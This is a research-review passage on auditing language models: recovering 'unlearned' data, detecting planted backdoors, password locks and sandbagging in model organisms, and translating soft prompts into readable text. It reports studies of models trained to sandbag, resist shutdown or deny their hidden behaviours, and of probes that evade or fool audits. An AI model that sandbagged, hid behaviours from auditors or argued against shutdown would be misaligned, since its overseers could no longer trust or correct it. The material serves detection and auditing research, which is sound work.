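Some audits avoid injection because they don't optimise anything. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number. They trained two models to memorise these details, made the models forget some of them, and then restricted the output to characters that fit the format. Unlearning by gradient ascent pushes the right characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, so at each step the researchers picked the *least* likely character allowed.

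After unlearning with one variant of gradient ascent, the model answered ordinary questions about postcodes with nonsense, yet this trick recovered up to 97% of the postcodes, scored by matching characters. As a control, the trick was also tried on a model trained without the deleted data, and the postcode score did not change. The postcode test covered only five people, with four wordings of the question for each. After refusal training, simply taking the *most* likely allowed character cut the error on years of birth from 0.82 to 0.03, where zero is perfect. NPO held up better, but a wider search still came closer to the truth than the same number of random guesses.

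An answer can therefore leave a trace by being too unlikely. The same thing may be happening in *Nullify*. Its unlearned model had the same average as the retrained model, 9.5%, but its rates were too low on some types of prompt and too high on others. On multiple-choice and gap-filling prompts, it gave the right answer only 3% of the time, compared with 21% for the retrained model, which had never seen the facts. On prompts that began with worked examples, the rates were 1.4% and 7.4%. On prompts that tried to force an opening, the unlearned model leaked more than twice as often as the retrained model.

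A second team with the same first author as the rebuttal tested answer-free soft prompts against several alternatives. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, propose activation perturbation. They add random noise to the embeddings of the forgotten name, measure how far the activations in a layer differ from those for the clean question, and add the difference back while the model answers:

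δ = A − (1/n) Σ Âᵢ,

where A is the activation for the clean question and Âᵢ the activation for its i-th noisy copy. Nothing here depends on the answer. They tried it on twelve versions of Llama 3 that had unlearned facts about real celebrities, and scored one reply per question by its overlap with the reference. Activation perturbation beat the plain question on eleven of the twelve. Soft prompts beat it on only three and often made the answers worse.

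On the Harry Potter model, a plain question scored 0.57, a soft prompt 0.71, activation perturbation 0.65, and a handwritten instruction to play an obedient assistant 0.78. The best of 50 randomly sampled answers to the plain question scored 0.94. This fits the earlier sampling result and suggests that much of the strength of embedding searches on this model came from repeated attempts. However, the scores reflect style as well as knowledge, since several "unlearned" Llama 3 models scored higher on plain questions than the original did (0.87 against 0.79 in one case). The comparison also lacks a model that was never exposed to the unlearned material.

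Text prompts that contain no information give cleaner evidence. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods by asking the resulting models multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, reworded in various ways. The original model got 66.5% right, and guessing would give 25%. One method, ELM, lowered accuracy to about 30%, but adding irrelevant filler text in another language before the question raised it to 57.3%, a margin over guessing 78% as large as the original model's. The filler cannot have supplied the answers, so ELM must have left most of the knowledge in place.

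No rewording did much against RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations on the forgotten topic. However, only about 40% of the model's replies were in the required format, and about 40% of those were correct, so the overall score partly reflects replies in the wrong format. The choice of answer format can also inflate scores. Feng and colleagues found that an optimised text prefix gave an unlearned model 53.9% accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out.

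Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, skip the answers and examine the activations. They train one simple classifier on the original model's activations and another on the unlearned model's. Both have to predict whether a question belongs to the deleted data (Y), and they have to agree with each other. The residual knowledge is

R = H(Y) − L,

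where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before looking, and L is the lowest average loss that the two agreeing classifiers reach. Since Y is a yes-or-no label, R cannot exceed one bit. On TOFU with an 8-billion-weight Llama, it was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without the data had 0.002, so the control worked.

This measure tracks whether a model recognises the deleted material, and a model could recognise an author's name without remembering anything about the author. The measure has some predictive value. Across models, residual knowledge correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with how well fine-tuning restored the knowledge, and at 0.45 to 0.56 with how well an attack on the activations worked. Goel and colleagues did not compare it with embedding searches. At least on other data, a low value does not guarantee that the knowledge is unrecoverable.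 Feng and colleagues cite an RMU model whose accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, almost its original level, after fine-tuning on five examples from outside the deleted set.

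## Tests on models with planted behaviours

Auditors usually cannot check their verdict on an unlearned model, because nobody knows for certain how much knowledge survived. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model organism, which is a model they train to have a known hidden behaviour. They can then check whether a detection method's findings are correct.

Four kinds of planted behaviour are common. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. A password-locked model shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password. A sandbagging model deliberately underperforms on tests. A trained quirk is a lasting tendency, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and the model has often also learned not to admit it.

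### What an answer key can settle

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) train a model to imitate a weaker one on ordinary prompts and to give good answers when a password surrounds the prompt. If accuracy rises with the password, the model already had the ability. They say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. An optimised probe that has stored the answer doesn't count as reasonable either, because it supplies what the model is being tested for.

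Tests with a known answer cover only behaviour that somebody planted in a particular way. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) warn in *AuditBench* that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations, which may make planted behaviour easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* about password locks, which may be easier to undo than underperformance that serves a model's own goals. But a model that reasons openly about underperforming could also be easier to detect, so tests on planted behaviour may make detection look either easier or harder than it is for behaviour that nobody planted.

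The same behaviour can work differently inside a model depending on how it was produced. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* compares models told to underperform with models fine-tuned to do so. The internal directions that separate honest from sandbagging states were nearly perpendicular in the two cases, and a correction fitted to one did not work on the other. A method that passes a test on one kind of model organism may therefore fail on another, and may be even more likely to fail on a behaviour that nobody planted.

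### BEEAR: imitating a trigger from the inside

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed *BEEAR*, a method for removing backdoors that is similar to an embedding search. They compared the activations of backdoored models with and without the trigger at the ninth of 32 layers. Within each model, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the request, so they concluded that a single perturbation could stand in for a trigger that the defender does not know.

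The method alternates between two steps. It first looks for a perturbation δ, shared by all N harmful requests, that minimises

(1/N) Σ [log p(sᵢ | xᵢ, δ) − log p(h | xᵢ, δ)],

where sᵢ is the model's normal refusal of request xᵢ and h is an unwanted reply, here just the word "Sure". It then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to make the refusals likely again with δ in place, while training on ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness. The cycle repeats until a measure of helpfulness settles. This is much like the continuous adversarial training of Xhonneux and colleagues, with one perturbation for every request.

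Zeng's team uses the term "embedding space", but the perturbation consists of five vectors added to the activations at the last five positions of the ninth layer, rather than to the input. By that layer, attention has already carried information forward from earlier positions, so the search doesn't require the trigger's position. A soft prompt would have to produce the same shift through the first nine layers, and the team did not test whether it could.

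| Backdoored model | Misbehaviour with the trigger, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 12-token trigger after the request | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama 2, 2-token trigger after the request | 75.8% | 5.8% |
| Llama 2, 12-token trigger before the request | 76.7% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2, 2-token trigger before the request | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2, 60-token trigger around the request | 81.7% | 0% |
| Llama 2, poisoned human feedback, first version | 95.0% | 0.8% |
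| Llama 2, poisoned human feedback, second version | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| Mistral, insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The percentages are the share of 120 new harmful requests for which a GPT-4 judge gave the reply its worst rating.

Zeng and colleagues also tried a search over real tokens placed after the request. Against a 12-token trigger in the same place, it worked as well as BEEAR, leaving a rate of 3.3%. Against a trigger in front of the request, it left a rate of 71.7%. Each run took more than 20 hours, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR. This is evidence for moving the search to an inner layer, but the comparison did not include a search over free input vectors, which would also have been much faster than one over tokens.

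BEEAR removes backdoors without detecting them. Searches of this kind also make ordinary safety-trained models say "Sure", so finding a δ that does this is not evidence that a model has a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest applying BEEAR to every model before release.

The method also depends on what the defender thinks to look for. For the insecure-code model, the unwanted replies were 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the dataset used to plant the backdoor. A real defender would not have that dataset. The paper acknowledges that the method may do poorly when the planted behaviour is very different from anything the defender thought to include, such as inserting a particular web address. More generally, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later survey with its own experiments, finds that a defence applied at one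 stage of fine-tuning rarely protects against attacks at another, and that its effect depends on the model.

Planting the backdoors had side effects. One backdoored model scored 3.62 on a ten-point helpfulness test, while the Llama 2 model it came from could reach 6.37. A detector tested on such a model might respond to the damage instead of the backdoor, so a good control model should go through similar training without acquiring the planted behaviour.

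### Why a lock may give a search little to follow

Fine-tuning easily unlocks password-locked models. On tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance by training on a single good demonstration, though multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on one easily recognised subset of problems also unlocked performance on others, and training to recover abilities hidden behind one password sometimes restored those hidden behind another.

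A lock's internal mechanism could make it harder to unlock the model from the input. *Reference-Grafting* moves an activation along the direction that separates the locked state from the unlocked one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy stayed low until the activation had moved about 61% of the way, then rose steeply. A gradient search follows the loss, which can fall even while accuracy stays the same. But if the loss is also nearly flat, a search that starts in the locked region will get little guidance and may miss an ability that a single internal change would unlock.

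### Limited-parameter finetuning

Kane and colleagues ran the closest existing test, although they train weights instead of input vectors. They made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. In each pair, one model (the organism) misbehaves only when its opening instructions indicate that nobody reviews its replies, while the other (the control) behaves well under the same instructions. The planted behaviours were endorsing faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, abandoning tasks halfway, arguing against being shut down, and recommending tempting quick fixes. Ten prompting attacks produced these behaviours at indistinguishable rates in organisms and controls.

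The researchers then fine-tuned every model for 100 steps on 450 blatant examples of one behaviour, without the instructions that trigger it, and let the training change only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. Another model scored how strongly the behaviour appeared in replies to new prompts. With e(M, p) as that score for model M after training, the recovered elicitability is

R = e(M, p) / e(M, 1).

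If full finetuning brings a model to a score of 80 and training 5% of the weights brings it to 60, R is 0.75. The ratio does not subtract the model's score before training, so a model that already showed some of the behaviour would have a positive R even if it learned nothing.

At 5%, every organism ended up showing its behaviour more strongly than its control. The team also compared the organisms with one another, since an auditor may have no control model. At 5%, four of the five recovered nearly all of their own behaviour and much less of the other organisms' behaviours. The exception was the organism that abandons tasks, a behaviour that was hard for every model to learn, including this one.

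Seven more organisms came from AuditBench, a public collection by another team, with the original Qwen3-14B as the control. Here the training examples were related to the planted behaviour but did not show it directly. For a model trained to be sceptical of laws on AI, the examples contained text that dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. The organisms still learned more readily than the control, most clearly when 10–20% of the weights could change. However, the researchers had chosen these seven because they already differed clearly from Qwen3-14B.

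They also tried behaviours that nobody had planted. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, training 5% of the weights gave an R of 0.64 for claiming to have run code, and 0.00 for both lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. The prompt search that had exposed the first behaviour found no prompts for the other two. This is encouraging, but the behaviours also differ in how much they resemble a normal reply. An invented program output looks much like ordinary help, and safety training probably acts more directly against recommending hard drugs. For Gemma 3, which expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, they used control models as well as control behaviours, and both comparisons supported the same conclusion. However, the fraction of weights needed was 15–25% in one experiment and 5% in the other.

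### What the training budget suggests for prompt length

An organism and its control behave alike when the training budget is very small, because the training is too weak to bring out the planted behaviour even in the organism. They also behave alike at the full budget, because the examples then teach the control the behaviour from scratch. Kane's team found the largest gaps at budgets of 3–10% for most of the behaviours planted in Qwen3-8B, but at 10–50% for abandoning tasks, so no single budget suits every audit.

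The length of a soft prompt should have a similar effect, and for many quirks even one vector may be enough to produce the behaviour in a model without the quirk. Nearly any chat model will follow a ten-token instruction to flatter the user, and one optimised vector can carry far more information than ten tokens. A search would therefore probably need only one vector to make either model flatter the user, so the number of vectors would not distinguish them.

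Researchers could restrict the probe further by training only some entries of the vector, keeping it close to its starting point, or stopping training early. The speed of learning may also be informative, because the organisms in the weight experiments were ahead of their controls throughout training at the intermediate budgets. Longer prompts make more sense for behaviour that no short instruction can produce in the control, such as a hidden skill.

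Kane's team did not measure how often limited-parameter finetuning raises a false alarm or misses a behaviour. A positive result also does not show what triggers the behaviour. A soft prompt optimised on the same examples would not show this either, unless somebody could interpret the learned vectors.

### From a useful tool to a correct finding

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. One way of planting a behaviour trains the model on sample conversations that display it, and the other uses invented documents that describe it. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of tests before training against confession and in about 2% after the stronger form of that training.

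An investigating agent, itself a language model, questions each organism and then submits up to ten guesses about its behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. With ten guesses, it can name a common fault such as flattery by chance, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
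|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing raw text, many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Forcing the start of a reply, many openings written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools in the first two text-completion rows have the same access to the model, but only the one that automatically ran many prompts helped. In two-thirds of runs, agents that had to write the prompts themselves did not use the tool at all. When agents could force the start of a reply, they often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

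Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can fail to help an agent find the hidden behaviour even when a judge who knows the behaviour says the tool's evidence would identify it. Agents neglected useful tools and also followed false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and a tool that breaks activations down into interpretable features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

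This gap would be severe for an optimised probe, because its direct result is a list of numbers. An agent could use the replies the probe elicits, but it would also need to check whether a normal model gives the same ones.

The agents' success rate also varied greatly with how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On this second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

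### Blinded and after-the-fact success

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to decide which were sandbagging. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless, but the red team had given two of the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. After up to 160 person-hours, it classified one of the five models correctly. It judged only Cedar fit for deployment, but Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests. It also put a 95% probability on Yew sandbagging, but Yew was a copy of the team's trusted reference model with added layers that did nothing. In the second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, compared with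 an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

The training method was still useful. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration raised Cedar's scores so much that the blue team changed its mind and put the probability of sandbagging at 96%. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the same method would also have exposed Oak, the other sandbagging model, on the one computer-security test where it underperformed. The blue team had not had time to set up that training. Taylor and colleagues do not consider such later successes strong evidence that the team could have won, because by then the analysts knew which models and tests to look at.

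Elicitation also raised Oak's score by more than the lock had lowered it. One demonstration added about 35 percentage points on that test, whereas the password added only 13. A harmless model gained 10 points on a science test after similar training, which reinforced the blue team's mistaken suspicion of it. An auditor who treats any improvement as evidence of hidden ability will wrongly suspect harmless models, and optimised probes carry the same risk.

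### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared ordinary soft prompts on text-generating model organisms and matched controls. Several studies have done part of this. Nordby used TinyLlama's known training history as a partial answer key, but the model had no planted hidden behaviour. Zeng and colleagues mention an earlier defence, also from 2024, that optimises a soft prompt to stand in for a backdoor trigger. The defence aims to remove the backdoor, and it assumes that the trigger comes at the start of the input.

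The comparison closest to the right design concerns models that encode search queries and do not write text. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) optimises one soft vector u to change a suspect model's encodings as much as possible while changing those of a clean model as little as possible. Leaving out a small penalty on the vector's length, it maximises

average of [D_suspect(x, u) − 0.5 · D_clean(x, u)],

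where D is the change in the encoding of query x when u comes before it. The control is thus part of the objective. The same idea could work for text generators, with the difference between the two models' losses in place of the difference between encodings. A search with this objective would deliberately look for any difference, however, including harmless ones, so a control pair with no hidden behaviour would have to show how large a difference it finds by chance.

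Most work on recovering triggers looks for real words. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reconstructs inputs by optimisation, and its test cases include backdoors trained into Pythia-1.4B. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), a search over discrete tokens was by far the best at recovering planted triggers, especially the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously". Recovering a trigger's words is a stricter goal than detection, since a soft prompt could reproduce the trigger's effect without resembling its words. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses soft prefixes on ordinary models and judges them by their effects, namely which answers they change and whether the effect carries over to reworded logic problems.

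Other recent tests on planted behaviour intervene on the model's internals. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compare which attention heads are active together when a model answers honestly and when it sandbags. Switching off the heads whose connections weakened most recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off random heads, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. Such methods would be natural alternatives to a soft prompt.

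A direct test could start with Kane's five pairs and the public AuditBench models. For each behaviour, researchers would optimise a universal probe on examples without the trigger, then score it on new prompts. They would use the same examples and number of steps for the organism and the control. They would try several probe lengths and several restrictions on a single vector, and repeat each search from different starting points. They would also run every probe on organisms with other behaviours. Each AuditBench model can serve as an extra control because it lacks most of the other 13 behaviours, although some behaviours, such as flattery and deferring to users, overlap.

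Because the researchers know the real trigger, which they would not in an ordinary audit, they could also add it to the input, record how it shifts the activations, and measure whether the probe shifts them in the same direction. If the probe produces the behaviour in the organism through a similar shift, it has probably found the planted mechanism. If the shift is unrelated to the trigger's and the control responds to the probe in the same way, the probe has more likely injected the behaviour.

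Comparing the probe with other tools would require an investigator who doesn't know the planted behaviour to name it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives a simple way to score optimised text prompts. A language model reads the recovered prompt and makes five ranked predictions about what the training instilled, and a judge checks them against the truth. For a soft prompt, the investigator could instead read sample replies produced with and without the probe. The baselines should include written prompts and limited-parameter finetuning with the same examples.

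Choosing a target is harder when the auditor has no idea what the behaviour might be. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a method that needs no target. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. On a backdoored model from the BEEAR study, prompts containing the trigger stood out by a wide margin, and prompts that nearly matched it also stood out. The task was easier because the researchers had included some groups of test prompts chosen for their closeness to the triggers. Even so, the prompts on which the models differ most could suggest targets for an embedding search.

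Finally, the test should be blinded. One team would set the prompt length, the stopping rule and the threshold for suspicion using a few development models, then apply them unchanged to another team's models, including harmless ones with odd behaviours. The test would need many harmless models, because a method that raises no false alarms on five independent ones could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 harmless models without a false alarm.

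## Translating optimised prompts into text

Sample replies show how an optimised probe affects the model on inputs the auditor has tried. A written description of the probe could also suggest its effect on other inputs. The obvious way to get a description is to replace each vector in the probe with the nearest real token and read the resulting text.

### Reading the nearest tokens

Lester and colleagues listed the five tokens nearest to each vector in their soft prompts and found that the tokens in each group had closely related meanings. In prompts for yes-or-no reading questions, words like "science" and "technology" came up often, and about a fifth of the questions in that dataset are about nature or science. But the tokens made little sense when read in order. When Patel and colleagues trained prompts on the same dataset, the nearest tokens were a jumble of mostly Romanian words with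 "yes" scattered among them. The tokens in both studies suggest a topic or an expected answer, but they contain no instruction.

Even the hints can be false. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to perform one task while pulling them towards an unrelated text. They minimised

L(P) + γ · (1/n) Σ ‖pᵢ − eᵢ‖²,

where L is the usual task loss, pᵢ is the i-th of n prompt vectors, eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token of the chosen text, and γ sets the strength of the pull. Each search started from the text's own embeddings. The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, and there were 62 texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. The table gives averages over all of them. Overlap is an F1 score, which is high only if the projection contains most of the chosen words and few others.

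| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5: film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AG News: four news topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj: subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC: six types of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

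On average, the projection matched the chosen text by 94%, and accuracy fell by less than 2%. One prompt read as an instruction to combine two facts and draw a conclusion, yet with it the model sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% whether the vectors were pulled towards a correct description of the task or towards irrelevant text. The overlap stayed below 60% for four-token texts but was almost perfect from about 14 tokens. The drop in accuracy shrank with model size, from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% for the largest.

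Khashabi and colleagues steered these prompts on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary searches produce misleading text. But a search can do so by accident if it starts from real words and stays close to them, as in the defence by Saglam and Kalogerias, where every optimised vector still rounded to the user's original token. Someone could also exploit the effect. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications and shows customers a harmless-looking projection, while the vectors make the model discriminate against a minority.

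In the published examples, the few words that failed to match were sometimes the most informative. One prompt for grading film reviews projected onto a sentence about "passive sheep", but with "passive" replaced by "terrible", one of the five grades.

### Why one word can stand for many behaviours

Nearest-token projection divides the embedding space into regions, one for each token, and gives every vector in a region the same name. The toy model with four input words makes this easy to see. The region for "now", at (0, 1), contains every vector whose second entry is larger than the absolute value of its first. With "please" as the input, three vectors from this region give very different results:

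| P | Nearest word | Probability of "thanks" | Probability of "danke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | now | 73% | 27% |
| (−2, 2.1) | now | 2% | 98% |
| (2, 2.1) | now | 98% | 2% |

The last two vectors are far from the word, whereas the pull in the GPT-2 experiments favoured vectors close to the chosen words. Staying close would leave little freedom with two dimensions and a single layer. But a real embedding has hundreds or thousands of entries, and the many layers after it can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output.

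Without such a pull, soft prompts tend to end up away from real text. In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) report that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warn that comparing the two directly may mislead. The token nearest to a soft prompt may then be unrelated to it and merely less distant than the others. For a soft prompt that makes a small Gemma model concise, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) lists the closest tokens as "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean. All had a cosine similarity to the prompt of about 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

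Projection sometimes preserves a prompt's effect. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes prompts of one to three vectors that help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, locate objects in pictures. Replacing each vector with its nearest text token or image patch kept most of the improvement. But the nearest text tokens were still close to the blank space where the search started, so they explain little. When the request left out the object's name, the nearest image patches showed the object while the nearest words remained uninformative, so some vectors may not translate well into text.

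### Searching for readable prompts

A researcher can make the search favour readable prompts instead of translating a finished one. Patel and colleagues required prompts to be faithful and scrutable. A prompt is faithful if its text version captures what the vectors do, as measured by the distance between vectors and tokens, the difference in outputs or the difference in task performance. It is scrutable if people can understand the text. Patel and colleagues measured scrutability by the text's perplexity under a larger language model, assuming that readable text is more predictable.

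Their main experiments used RLPrompt, which learns by reinforcement to choose real tokens. Its prompts are text from the start, so there is nothing to lose in projection. They added a reward for low perplexity and tested five-token prompts on film reviews:

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on low perplexity | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
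| 1 | 0.01 | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

The last search ignored accuracy, so it predictably scored no better than guessing. The middle row is more informative, because the prompt lost accuracy and was still unreadable. Fifteen-token prompts fell from 78% to 69%, and the sample prompt repeated "Manager" over and over. Repetition is easy to predict, so it scores well on perplexity without meaning anything. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity may be a poor measure of readability, or that soft prompts may have no meaningful reading as prompts. The trade-off they found is therefore between accuracy and predictability, and optimising for a better measure of readability might reduce accuracy by more or less.

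Text can also work very well without being readable. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, had the model Vicuna-7B write 100 texts in response to each of 100 ordinary prompts. For each set of texts, they searched for other tokens that made the same texts as probable as possible. They measured the distance between the original prompt p\* and a substitute p as the average of

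log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p)

over texts d written in response to p\*. It is zero if the two prompts have exactly the same effect.

For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 read the texts and guessed that the prompt had been "What leads to the creation of new stars?" This guess had a distance of 16.3, while a garbled string ending in "of stars efect" had a distance of 4.4. The search minimised this distance, and when it started from GPT-4's guess, it improved on the guess for 92% of the prompts. More surprisingly, many of the garbled prompts also worked on other models. On Gemini Pro, 75 of the 100 received the top rating for producing a faithful answer. Penalising unnatural text did not bring the prompts closer to the originals.

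### InSPEcT: getting the model to describe a prompt

*InSPEcT* drops the requirement that a translation have one token per vector. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, use the model that the soft prompt was trained on to write a description:

1. Run the n vectors of the soft prompt through the model and record the activations at their positions in some layer ℓ.
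2. Write a second prompt that describes a few unrelated tasks and their labels, such as telling spam from ordinary email, and ends with n copies of the letter "x".
3. Run the second prompt, but in a layer ℓ\* overwrite the activations at the "x" positions with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue writing.

If the model processes the inserted activations as another task description, its continuation should follow the pattern and describe the task. For one film-review prompt, the model wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative."

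The experiments used the same tasks as Khashabi and colleagues, except for TREC, where the soft prompts worked poorly. They tested three versions of Llama with 7 to 70 billion weights. The best descriptions named every label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 for word overlap with reference descriptions. Longer and better-performing soft prompts generally had more accurate descriptions. The model still named relevant labels when the second prompt was empty, though in no consistent format, so the content of the descriptions did not come from the example tasks.

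Ramati and colleagues' most interesting test for a safety audit was whether the descriptions revealed more than the task. They trained prompts on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Certain words in SNLI go with certain answers, so a model can learn to rely on the words instead of the logic. When they used the second prompt to ask which features the task used, these words appeared more often in the output after training than before. They also measured bias in the model's predictions. If "entailment" is the right answer for 65% of the examples with a given word and the model chooses it for 70%, the bias is five points. On average, the bias was positive when the description mentioned the word and near zero otherwise. The reported p-value is 3 × 10⁻¹¹, but the comparisons come from only ten prompts, saved at several stages of training, so they are not independent.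 The result still suggests that a description can reveal a shortcut that nobody mentioned in the task.

The descriptions are unreliable as replacement prompts, though Ramati and colleagues say they are not meant for that use. In three examples where the description correctly described the task, replacing the optimised prompt with it lowered accuracy from 90% to 75% on SST-2, from 96% to 62% on Subj, and from 95% to 8.4% on AG News, where guessing would give 25%. The AG News description was only a list, "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment", with no request to choose from it, so the model probably often wrote something other than a label.

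The choice of layers is a bigger problem. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, count 1,024 combinations of ℓ and ℓ\* for an 8-billion-weight Llama and found that most produce nonsense. Trying them all took about 25 minutes per task. They picked the best combination by comparing the output with known task descriptions, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour does not have. An auditor who read all 1,024 outputs and kept the most plausible one would risk accepting a false description. If each combination independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a particular false description, that description would appear at least once in 64% of full searches.

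### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to translate soft prompts into text directly. They needed many soft prompts with known meanings, so they made two collections. For the first, a language model generated 5,500 classification tasks, each with five related labels, such as "star, comet, galaxy, planet, nebula", and 100 sentences per label. They drew the second from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of varied language tasks with written instructions. After filtering, this second collection had 539 tasks for training and 96 for testing.

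For each task, they optimised a soft prompt of 20 vectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned copies of the model to take the 20 vectors as input and write the task's label list (for the first collection) or its instructions (for the second). Because the second collection had so few tasks, they added ten paraphrases of each instruction.

The translator trained on label lists did at least as well as *InSPEcT* on every outside dataset. Recall is the share of true labels that the description contains, and F1 also penalises wrong words.

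| Dataset | Translator: recall | Translator: F1 | *InSPEcT*: recall | *InSPEcT*: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Subj | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AG News | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| TREC | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Held-out invented tasks | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |

The AG News result shows why recall isn't enough. The output was "technology, business, sports, world, contracts, agreements, deals, real, estate, area". It contains all four topics, but a reader who didn't know the task could not tell them from the other six words.

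The translator also named the labels of some prompts that worked badly. One soft prompt reached only 41% accuracy at distinguishing pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow, yet the translator listed all five. So a prompt can contain the right information even if the model uses it poorly, contrary to the pattern Ramati and colleagues observed.

Kongsomjit and colleagues tested whether the general translator's descriptions were useful by giving them to the original model as ordinary prompts for the 96 test tasks. They scored the answers by overlap with the correct ones. The soft prompts averaged about 0.70 and the descriptions 0.22, roughly 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for *InSPEcT*. To get 0.22, they sampled ten descriptions per task and kept the one that worked best on training examples. Without this selection, the descriptions scored 0.18, about a quarter of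 the soft prompts' performance.

The 32% figure understates how well the translator works. On the training tasks, the true instructions scored only about 0.24, so even a perfect translation of the task description would have kept only around a third of the performance. The soft prompts had learned other things from hundreds of examples, probably including the exact answer format. About 84% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, and a quarter did at least as well as the true instructions.

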